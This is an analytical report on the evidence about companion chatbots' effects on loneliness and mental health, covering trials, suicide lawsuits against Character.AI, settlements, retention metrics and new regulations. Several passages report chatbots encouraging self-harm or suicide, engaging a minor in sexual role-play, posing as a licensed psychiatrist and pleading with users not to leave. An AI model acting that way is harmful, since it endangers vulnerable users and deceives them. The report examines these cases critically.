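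How a chatbot conversation affects someone also depends on what they would otherwise be doing, so the same conversation could leave one person worse off and another better off. A student with many neighbours on the corridor might otherwise talk to one of them, and the Canadian trial suggests that the chatbot is then a poor choice. Someone like Ruth on a bad day might otherwise sit alone, which made people lonelier within fifteen minutes in De Freitas's experiment.

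On average, talking to a friendly chatbot probably makes people feel less lonely for a while. No trial has shown that an ordinary companion app, rather than one designed for wellness, makes people less lonely over weeks. Nor has any of these trials shown that being assigned a companion makes people lonelier than doing something else on their own. The case for average harm depends on studies of people who chose how much to use chatbots. Those studies find weak correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. Companies therefore have decent evidence that a companion can ease a lonely evening, but not that it cures loneliness.

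### People who choose a companion

Almost everyone in these trials used a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to, usually for pay. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. People who seek one out are often lonelier, pick a character they like and tell it things they wouldn't tell a stranger. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects of companions vary a good deal with age, attachment style and patterns of use, so the average for trial participants may be a poor guide to the effect on people who choose to use one.

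People who seek out a companion may benefit more than people assigned a chatbot in a trial, because they need it more. They may also be more easily harmed, because they talk for hours instead of ten minutes and have fewer people to notice if something goes wrong. Trials may still reproduce some of the real experience for existing companion users. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, such users came to see an unfamiliar chatbot much as they saw their own.

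An average can also hide large effects on the most relevant participants, those who would have sought out a companion chatbot anyway. Suppose they make up one participant in twenty, and talking to a chatbot lowers their loneliness by 10 points but doesn't change anyone else's. The average benefit would be half a point, which none of these trials could have detected. The trials would also have missed a harm of the same size to the same people. Very rare harms are even harder to detect. Even if nobody came to serious harm in a month-long trial of 981 people, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 36,000 of Character.AI's 12 million users.

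## Deaths, lawsuits and what they establish

Most of what the public knows about the rarest and most serious harms comes from bereaved families, their lawyers and state officials. The material ranges from public chat logs to settlements with secret terms. A log can prove that a chatbot sent a child a particular message, but it is much harder to prove that the message, or the months of use around it, led to the child's death. As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have decided that question for any companion chatbot.

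### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), she alleges that he began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. By June he had grown withdrawn and left a school basketball team. He was late for school six times because he couldn't wake up, and he once fell asleep in class. A therapist who saw him five times at the end of 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know he used the app. His parents confiscated his phone five days before he died, after trouble at school.

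Garcia describes her son Sewell's use as a "harmful dependency". When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices to use instead. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new email address so that he could create another Character.AI account. He paid for the $9.99 subscription with a card meant for snacks at school. If all this is right, Sewell must have looked like an excellent customer in the company's data. He kept coming back and upgraded to the paid plan, and any extra account would have counted as a new sign-up.

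### What chat logs prove

Chat logs are the strongest evidence in these cases because they record what the software produced. Garcia's complaint reproduces sexual role-play between several characters and her son, who had mentioned his age in his chats. She also alleges that after he expressed suicidal thoughts, one character kept bringing up suicide.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued in September 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which summarises their case, says she told a character called Hero that she was planning a suicide letter. It also cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought other help for her.

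Chat logs may not show what the chatbot originally wrote, because Character.AI lets users rewrite its replies. It labels those messages "edited". Some of the messages Garcia recovered carry that label, and she concedes she can't tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful. The company should have the originals. In a Texas case, the families' lawyers say none of the chats they cite were edited, according to KIOS's *Lawsuit* (2024).

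A genuine log can also support opposite readings. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), an early ruling in Garcia's case, quotes an exchange in which Sewell told a character that the world was cruel but that he would keep living so they could be together. In their last exchange, moments before his death, he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character urged him to. A defender of the app could cite the first exchange to argue that the character gave him a reason to live, and a critic could cite the second to argue that it drew him towards death. Neither exchange can show what he would have done without the app.

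The first widely reported death involved Chai. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two, who had spent six weeks confiding his fears about climate change to a Chai chatbot called Eliza. His widow showed the paper the conversations and said that without them he would still be alive. She knew him far better than any outsider could, but she couldn't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Chai's founders told *Vice* that they had since added a message offering help when users raise such subjects. One of them, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame the underlying open model, because Chai itself had tuned it to be more emotional, fun and engaging. The man's use of the app would have increased its Day-30 retention if he was still using it on day 30.

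Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 with many passages of the complaint blacked out, and filed the full text on 7 October. According to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, one chatbot told a user unhappy with their appearance to stop eating, and another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. Reuters adds that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. Someone was in danger if a distressed teenager received such a reply, but if an investigator provoked it, it proves only that the model could produce it.

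One item in the filing with a clearer history is a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves. Even if the user's account of the chat were inaccurate, the email would show that someone had warned the company.

### From allegation to cause

A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers need a reasonable basis for what they put in it, but nobody has yet cross-examined a witness. They often write "on information and belief" for claims the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Garcia alleges on this basis that her son used Character.AI's voice feature, which she infers from an email the company sent him about it in January 2024. Public records suggest that the feature reached all users only in March, after his death, but paying subscribers had it earlier,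 so she may be right.

Her central claim, that the app caused her son's decline, is also an inference. She says he began to withdraw, sleep poorly and have trouble at school in the months after he started using the app, and that timing supports her claim. But depression can also make a teenager withdraw, sleep badly and spend more time on a phone, and it often begins at about that age. Both explanations could be true. He may already have been becoming ill when he turned to the characters for comfort, then lost sleep over them and become worse.

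A complaint filed in Texas in December 2024 concerns two children who used Character.AI. One, an autistic boy, started using it at 15. Within six months he was despondent and prone to rages, and he had lost 20 pounds, according to Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims*. When he complained about limits on his screen time, a character replied that it sometimes understood why children kill their parents. His family alleges that another character encouraged him to harm himself, and that he did. The other child first used the app at nine, and her family alleges that it exposed her to sexual content.

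Character.AI declined to discuss the Texas suit but told KIOS that it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive content less likely. In response to Kentucky's suit, it said that safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for minors. It also said it was disappointed that the state had sued after months of discussion (WKMS, *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). Google says that it is a separate company and had no part in developing Character.AI's products.

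| Case | Main allegation or finding | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Florida (2024) | App contributed to a boy's suicide | Settled |
| Two families, Texas (2024) | Self-harm, sexual content, hostility to parents | Settled |
| Peralta family, Colorado (2025) | App contributed to a girl's suicide | Settled |
| Kentucky (2026) | Unsafe product, deceptive claims of safety | No reported ruling |
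| Pennsylvania (2026) | Chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist | No reported ruling |
| Italy and Replika (2023–2025) | Breaches of data protection law | Fine of €5 million |

### Regulators and state lawsuits

A regulator's finding carries more weight than an allegation because officials have investigated and given the company a chance to respond, but it covers only matters the regulator has the power to decide. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had not checked ages, despite saying that minors couldn't use Replika. Luka had added an age check by then, but the authority found that deficient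 too. The authority didn't rule on whether Replika had harmed any user.

American officials haven't got that far with Character.AI. Several states began investigating after Garcia sued, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the investigation has identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The officials have seen more of the evidence than the public has, but no court has confirmed their suspicions.

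Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and had given a fake licence number, according to CBS News. The state should be able to prove this fairly easily by comparing the chat log with its own register of psychiatrists. It doesn't need to show that anyone took the chatbot's advice, so a victory would reveal little about harm.

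Kentucky's suit was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). This suit, too, relies largely on consumer protection law, and it seeks $2,000 per count. The state could win by showing that the company misled parents about safety, without proving that the app caused a particular child's death.

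### The Florida ruling of May 2025

Character.AI, its founders and Google asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case. To rule on the request, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they made a plausible legal claim. Her decision, published on 21 May 2025, let most of the claims proceed. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress, partly because any such conduct was directed at Garcia's son.

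The ruling's account of the facts repeats Garcia's allegation that Sewell "became addicted to the app" within a couple of months, as the judge had to at that stage. It is not a finding by the judge, though it could be misread as one. The same account at one point dates his death a year late.

The defendants mainly argued that the chatbots' words are speech, which users have a right to receive under the US First Amendment. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games but, in her view, had not explained why words that a language model puts together express anything.

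The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, whereas the strict liability that Garcia relied on applies to defective products. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and characters that stutter, say "uhm" and appear to be typing. The distinction matters for retention because many of the features that bring users back are design choices. A company that calls them good storytelling may still have to defend them in court as parts of a product.

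Conway held that Garcia's negligence claim sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. A jury could still have rejected the allegations underlying this ruling.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by an American free speech group, calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that she was uncomfortable with the question, citing her qualifier "at this stage". Both have a point about how little she decided, since she refused to dismiss the case early and no later stage resolved the question. Character.AI responded that it aimed to provide a space that is "engaging and safe", according to the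 Free Speech Center.

### The settlements of January 2026

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle the families' suits. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies disclosed no terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the number of settled cases at five. They include suits over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

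A settlement without an admission decides no fact about cause. If a company cares only about money, the most it should be willing to pay is:

Highest acceptable settlement = chance of losing × damages + cost of a trial

If a jury might award $50 million and a trial would cost $3 million, even a company with a 10% chance of losing should pay up to $8 million to avoid the trial, and one with a 60% chance up to $33 million. Outsiders could learn something from the settlement amount, but the companies have kept it secret. Families may also settle a strong case, for example to spare themselves a trial about their child's last months.

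The settlements also meant that no jury would hear the evidence. A trial might have made internal documents public, along with expert testimony about the teenagers' phones and medical records.

CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company still faces investigations by US states and foreign regulators, as well as private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but states can keep enforcing their laws. Families have also sued OpenAI over the deaths of a 16-year-old in California and a 23-year-old in Texas who had confided in ChatGPT. Nolan reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility for the 16-year-old's death.

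### Heavy use as a defect and as an asset

The families' lawyers treat heavy use as a sign that the product is defective. Garcia alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to seem human so that people would use them "more than they otherwise would". In her account, her son's lost sleep and search for old devices show that the design worked as intended. Kentucky alleges that the company put engagement before children's well-being, and cites a news report that young people are "extremely addicted" to the app.

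Investors have reason to value the same behaviour. Garcia notes that a funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz valued Character.AI at $1 billion before it had any revenue. The investors may have been paying for the founders and the technology as well as the audience, but an audience is worth more if it keeps using the product. Meetali Jain, one of the families' lawyers, told Popular Science that a child hooked early is worth more to a company than an adult because the child will be a customer for longer. Garcia (2025) argued in testimony to the US Senate that children's emotional dependence means market dominance.

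The amount of use alone does not show whether a user is dependent on a chatbot or enjoys it, and investors can profit from either. Garcia's complaint is more persuasive where it describes what her son's use displaced and how he behaved when he lost access. If a court found those details to be true, they could distinguish dependence from enjoyment.

Lawyers can be as careless with usage figures as companies. Kentucky's complaint cites more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month as a sign of the app's scale, and gives 20 million monthly users. That averages 100 minutes per user a month, or a little over three minutes a day. At about the same time, Character.AI's chief executive claimed an average of 80 minutes a day. Both figures could be right only if the 80-minute average covered just the people who used the app on a given day, and if they were about 4% of monthly users, which seems unlikely.

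### Why counting deaths can't settle the question

Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users. If people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, whether or not they use the app, about 1,200 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

Expected deaths = 12,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1,200 a year

So 1,200 users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 60 more or 60 fewer deaths a year.

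| Effect of the app on risk | Deaths a year | Difference | Difference as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5% | 1,140 | 60 fewer | 0.0005% |
| None | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it by 5% | 1,260 | 60 more | 0.0005% |

Sixty deaths a year would be a disaster and sixty lives saved a great achievement, but neither would be noticeable in any retention figure. If 10% of users would otherwise have stayed, including all sixty who died, retention would fall only to 9.9995%. The harm may even raise retention before a death, since a person in growing distress may open the app more often.

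The number of known cases also can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall. A death leads to a lawsuit when a family finds the chats, suspects a connection and hires a lawyer. Lawsuits don't record the cases where someone decides to live after talking to a chatbot. The thirty students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt are known only because researchers surveyed them. Lawsuits could also rise because publicity teaches more parents what to look for on a child's phone.

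Even with a perfect count of deaths, it would be hard to tell whether the app had an effect. With 1,200 deaths expected, chance alone would typically move the annual total up or down by about 35, so a difference of 60 would barely stand out. A small error in the assumed rate could also account for that difference. If people like Character.AI's users died at a rate of 10.5 per 100,000 without the app, 1,260 deaths would be normal. Lonely people probably have a higher rate, and they are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who don't use one.

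The timing of a death can also mislead. Suppose the average user spends 40 minutes of a sixteen-hour waking day on the app, or about 4%. Even if deaths had nothing to do with use, about 50 of the 1,200 would happen during those minutes. A person's use of the app just before death is therefore weak evidence by itself, and what the chatbot wrote matters much more.

Conversely, a small average increase in risk cannot show that the app probably caused a particular death. If the app raised the risk by 5%, about 60 of the 1,260 deaths would be extra. Without other evidence about a particular user who died, the estimated chance that the app made the difference would be about 60 in 1,260, or just under 5%. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, so every family that relied on the average alone would lose. A family needs evidence about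 its own child, such as chats, journals and medical records.

### What a single case can still show

A well-documented case can show how a harm could happen. A companion chatbot's model continues the scene the user has begun. In Sewell's last exchange, neither he nor the character mentioned death, and in a love story the likely reply to someone offering to come home is "please do". A filter that looked for words about suicide could easily have missed it. The model could give that reply without anyone at the company intending it, and a model that stays in character well, which users usually want, may be more likely to do so. Engineers can test for this weakness without knowing how many people it has hurt.

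The record is also fairly strong on what Character.AI could have foreseen. A Google paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot, acknowledged in February 2022 that people tend to treat humanlike software as human even when they know what it is. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas), co-wrote the paper and launched Character.AI that September. Newspapers reported the Belgian man's death in March 2023, eight months before Juliana Peralta died and eleven before Sewell did. The paper and the news reports make it hard to argue that nobody could have imagined the danger, though they don't prove that the founders expected a child to die.

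Third, a case can show that a safeguard was missing. Replika was referring users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line in 2021, before Character.AI existed, so a companion app could do this. If Juliana mentioned her intention 55 times and the app never sought help, as *60 Minutes* reported, its design failed, whatever its average effect on users. A referral might still not have saved her. In the programme's test of Character.AI in late 2025, researchers clicked past a suicide-help message and went on chatting.

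An app that prevents more deaths than it causes is arguably worth having despite cases like these. Suppose Character.AI prevented 100 suicides a year and caused 60. Closing it would then lead to 40 more deaths a year. But the company could keep the conversations that help people and add a human crisis counsellor for users who talk about dying. If that prevented even half of the 60 deaths without driving away the people the app helps, the company couldn't justify leaving out the counsellor by pointing to the lives the app saves.

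## Measures that could show whether users are served

Companies that run companion apps could learn far more about their users than they can from retention alone. They can usually email everyone who ever signed up, and they can change the app for a random group of users, as Chai and Meta already do when they test new models. These two methods are almost enough to fill most of the gaps in the retention argument.

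### Asking the people who left

To find out how former users are doing, a company could take everyone who signed up in one week and, three months later, ask them all the same questions, whether or not they still use the app. It would ask how they sleep, whom they see and, if they stopped using the app, why. The survey has to start from sign-ups so that it includes people who quit early. Zhang and colleagues followed up 108 people who had quit Character.AI, but recruited only those who had used it for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Their sample therefore left out people who disliked the app and quit within days.

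People leave or cut back on companion chatbots for many different reasons. Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* relied less on their companions once their exams were over or their social lives had improved, and one deleted the app after no longer needing the distraction. Another left because the relationship "wasn't healthy", and others ran out of things to talk about. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes a teenager who quit Character.AI after realising they had spent a whole summer on it, and others who left because they found it too censored. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user who stopped when the platform asked to verify their face. Users who leave or cut back probably include some who got what they came for, such as the students who had finished their exams, and some who didn't, such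 as the teenager who lost a summer.

Such surveys can mislead because many people don't answer, as happened in Zhang's survey. Suppose a company writes to 1,000 former users, 370 reply, and 222 of those (60%) are glad they left. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the people who didn't reply are glad, to 85%, if all of them are. The company can narrow that range by paying a random sample of those people well to answer.

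### Removing the hooks

To test whether people return because of manipulative features, a company could randomly give new users the ordinary app or a version whose characters say goodbye without pleading with them to stay, then compare Day-30 retention. Existing users would be a poor sample because those who disliked the pleading may have already left.

Hooks at the end of a conversation can only affect people who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an early version of the study of goodbyes, reports farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the wellness app Flourish. In very long conversations the share rose above half. Removing the hooks would therefore mostly change the app for its heaviest users. The company should report results for those users separately,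 since a small average effect could hide a large effect on them.

The test has two weaknesses. A model trained to prolong sessions may learn to move its hook, such as a hint of a secret, to a few messages before the goodbye. And a fall in retention doesn't prove that the hooks were trapping anyone, because people who came for a melodramatic vampire character may find a polite one dull. The company therefore has to ask users as well.

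### Limits, regret and endorsement

Letting users set their own limits allows them to show what they want through their actions. The company would ask a random half of its users, during the day, whether they would like a nightly cut-off starting the next day. It would then count how many set one early enough to constrain them and still have it a month later. *Digital Addiction*, a study of social media, found that most people offered such a tool did so. If few companion users accept, they may be content, may not have noticed the setting, or may feel unable to turn away a character that says it gets lonely. Some who accept will switch to a rival app after the cut-off.

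Questions about regret should be specific. "How much of last night's conversation do you wish you had spent on something else?" is better than "Do you regret using this app?", which invites people to admit to a bad habit. Every few months, users would also answer a separate question about whether they are glad to use the app as much as they do, because someone can regret one late night and still approve of their use overall.

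Users' answers depend on when they are asked. People are likely to be generous just after a warm conversation, and the teenagers who wrote about quitting Character.AI often came to regret their use only gradually. Shame can also distort the answers, since a man who thinks his friends would laugh at his AI girlfriend may report regret when he is only embarrassed. Someone with nobody else to talk to may endorse the app because they can't imagine an alternative.

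### Paying people to take a break

None of these measures shows whether users are better off than they would have been without the app. Researchers can test this by paying some users to stop. The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), which studied Facebook. The researchers asked users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the willing users to deactivate before the 2018 US midterm elections, while the others carried on as usual.

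People who deactivated Facebook spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported higher subjective well-being. After the break, they used Facebook much less than the other group and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of estimating a product's benefit to people may overstate it. The result means that people can return to a product every day and still overestimate how much they would miss it.

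No trial that pays people to take a break from a companion app appears to have been published. The closest is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 625 American ChatGPT users. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of their conversation topics.

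The people who stopped using chatbots for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Their emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

All of these people had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month, yet they were slightly less lonely without it. The effect didn't depend on how much time they had spent each day, but those with the oldest accounts gained most from stopping, which is evidence against treating long retention as proof of benefit. The result doesn't show that ChatGPT serves people badly overall, because a loneliness questionnaire doesn't measure the help they got with their work. It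 also needs to be replicated, because Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects three times as large, and 26% of the one-day group didn't finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

A paid break from a companion would be harder to run. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached companion users might refuse any reasonable sum. Those who accepted might grieve for the first few days, so researchers who surveyed them in the first week could mistake the pain of separation for the loss of a benefit. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI relationship ended, particularly among the strongly attached. Researchers should therefore announce the break well ahead, promise that the character will still be there afterward, and measure well-being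 repeatedly for at least a month. They should also exclude anyone who relies on the app in a crisis, so the trial can't show what the app does for the people with the most at stake.

### Products people wish did not exist

A paid break measures what one person gains by stopping while everyone else continues, which gives the wrong answer for some products. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real money. By the standard measure, both platforms benefited the students. But a platform can also harm people who don't use it, for instance by leaving them out of what their friends are doing. When the economists included this harm, they found a net loss. Large shares of active users preferred that the platform not exist, a situation the economists call a product market trap.

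Suppose a student's social life would be worth 10 to her if Instagram did not exist, 7 if everyone including her uses it, and 2 if she alone stays away. She would want at least 5 to quit by herself, but she would give up as much as 3 to make Instagram disappear for everyone. Measuring only the first amount would suggest that Instagram is worth 5 to her. She has good reasons to open it every day, even though she would be better off if it did not exist.

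Companion apps probably trap people less in this way, because people don't miss social events by not having a chatbot. But a similar trap could develop more slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that when people give their attention to a companion, their friends and family lose it. If enough of Ruth's friends spent their evenings with chatbots, she would have fewer visitors and more reason to open her own app. Researchers could ask users whether they would rather live in a world without companion apps. However, users have nothing at stake when they answer a hypothetical question, and someone who loves a character may hear it as a request to wish the character dead.

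### Two apps with the same retention

Suppose two companion apps, Hearth and Lantern, both have a Day-30 retention of 20%. Each company randomly divides 10,000 new users into two groups of 5,000 and removes the farewell hooks for one group. On day 30, it asks everyone still using the app whether they are glad to use it as much as they do, and everyone answers.

| | Hearth | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
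| Still there on day 30, with hooks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still there on day 30, without hooks | 900 | 400 |
| Glad of their use, with hooks | 800 | 350 |
| Glad of their use, without hooks | 740 | 280 |

Without hooks, Hearth keeps 90% as many users as it does with them, and Lantern keeps 40% as many. Chance would rarely move either app's retention by more than about 1.5 percentage points, so Lantern's fall from 20% to 8% is not due to chance. Farewell hooks in actual apps would probably have a much smaller effect, because few conversations include a goodbye.

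The two rows on gladness also suggest which users the hooks keep. At Lantern, the hooks raise the number of users by 600, but the number who are glad of their use rises by only 70.

Share of hook-kept users who are glad = (350 − 280) ÷ (1,000 − 400) = 12%

At Hearth, the same calculation gives 60 out of 100, or 60%. It assumes that the hooks don't drive anyone away or change how the other users feel.

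Lantern's retention therefore doesn't show that its users benefit. Most of its returning users come back because of the hooks, and few of those users are glad they do. But 280 people return to the plain version and are glad of it, so Lantern isn't worthless. For Hearth, the evidence supports the claims that people return for what the product gives them and that they endorse their use of it, but it doesn't show that they are better off. The 800 contented users might sleep badly and not mind, and nobody has surveyed the 4,000 who left. Testing whether Hearth benefits its users would require paying some of them to take a break and surveying former users.

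Lantern's owner has much less reason to run this test, because acting on the result would mean losing 60% of the users it retains. If testing is voluntary, the companies that do it will tend to be those in Hearth's position.

### Counting serious incidents

To track harms too rare for a survey or trial to detect, a company has to count incidents across all its users:

Incidents per million users = incidents in a month ÷ users that month × 1,000,000

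A company can count the times when a user described a plan for suicide and the chatbot offered no help or encouraged it. This is a better measure than deaths, because a company often won't hear of a death and can't tell what caused it. Suppose an app with 12 million users finds 600 such failures in a month, or 50 per million users. If 300 of them involved the app's 1.2 million minors, the rate is 250 per million for minors and 28 for adults, a ninefold difference that the average hides. Users who have told the app about a mental illness most need it to respond well, and calculating their rate separately would show whether it fails them more often.

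A company that searches harder will find more failures, so a high failure rate may mean the company is good at detecting them. A company could also lower its rate by banning everyone who mentions suicide, leaving them to look for comfort elsewhere. Readers therefore need to know how the company searches and how many users it removes. Outsiders could check the figures by holding scripted conversations with the app and seeing how often it responds properly.

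### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to regulate how companion apps hold their users and what their makers must report.

| Rule | Main demands | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocols; a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | In force; reports start on 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | For minors, default time limits and a ban on discouraging breaks; independent audits | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
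| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | For minors, no reward loops or messages that simulate abandonment | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Seven companies must explain how they test and limit harm | No rule, settlement or enforcement action reported by summer 2026 |
| China's interim measures | No design that induces dependence, at any age; break reminders; easy exit | In force since 15 July 2026 |

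SB 243 will produce the first public statistics, but they will be hard to use. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), the yearly report may contain only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the company's protocols. It won't give the number of users or their ages, so readers can't calculate referral rates. If one app reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 4,000, the first app's users might be more troubled, its detection might be better, or it might have ten times as many users. Companies must measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, but Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

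SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming to have emotions, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no push notifications and can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

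The law will also create something like the hook-removal test. From July 2027, seventeen-year-olds in California should have apps without pleading or notifications, while eighteen-year-olds may still have both. Comparing how many in each group return would show the combined effect of the law's restrictions, but not the effect of removing pleading and notifications alone, because the limits on time and memory take effect on the same day.

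In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies including OpenAI and Meta to provide information for a study of how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reported nearly a year later that nothing had come of the inquiry. State attorneys general may act sooner. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that 52 of them settled with Meta in August 2026 over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and harmful to children, and that Colorado's attorney general said chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

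Of these rules, only China's protect an adult like Owen from dependence itself. Companies may not cater to users so much that the users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. The app must remind everyone to take a break after two hours of continuous use and warn those who show signs of overdependence. Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies must also file a safety assessment at certain points, such as when they reach a million registered users. The assessment covers users' ages and how long they use the service, but Just Security points out that it doesn't score dependence as a separate category.

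Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their user-made personas on the day the Chinese rules took effect, ten days after announcing it. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed its users to its own companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Surveying the personas' users in June and again in the autumn could have served as a very large deactivation study, but ten days' notice left researchers little time to prepare one.

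None of these rules appears to require a company to contact former users or to compare its users with similar people who don't use the app. They regulate particular practices, which is easier to enforce, but compliance doesn't show whether the product helps anyone.

### Privacy, cost and gaming

People tell companions things they tell nobody else, so any demand for more data deserves suspicion. Most of these measures, including random assignment, limits, surveys and paid breaks, work without access to the chats. Counting incidents requires at least letting software scan them. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues analysed chat histories donated by Character.AI users, they had a language model paraphrase every excerpt they published. If incidents are counted by age and vulnerability, a report of one death among thirteen-year-olds in a small state could identify the child. Companies can publish such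 figures in broad groups, but they would still be keeping a record of who is vulnerable, and the Character.AI sale shows that such records can end up with a new owner.

Trade associations complained that compliance would be burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would hit startups disproportionately, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119. Until 2032, the law exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million from submitting and publishing audit summaries. Based on the available revenue figures, this exemption, which was meant for small firms, covers the best-known companies in the business, Character.AI, Replika and Chai.

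These measures needn't cost much. Zhao and colleagues offered each person in the two-week group up to about $102 and each person in the one-day group about $28, or roughly $40,000 for all 625 people. Even with researchers' salaries, the total would be small compared with Character.AI's computing bill. A startup with 5,000 users couldn't run such a trial alone, but it might reasonably rely on one that several companies pay for together.

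A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about how to measure well-being. In the ChatGPT trial, loneliness fell but general well-being didn't measurably change, so a critic and a defender of the product could each cite a true result. A company that chooses its scale after seeing the data can choose a flattering one. Companies should name their measures in advance, include several, such as loneliness, life satisfaction, sleep and time with friends, and publish all the results. People who define well-being differently would still weigh the results differently, but they would be working from the same data.

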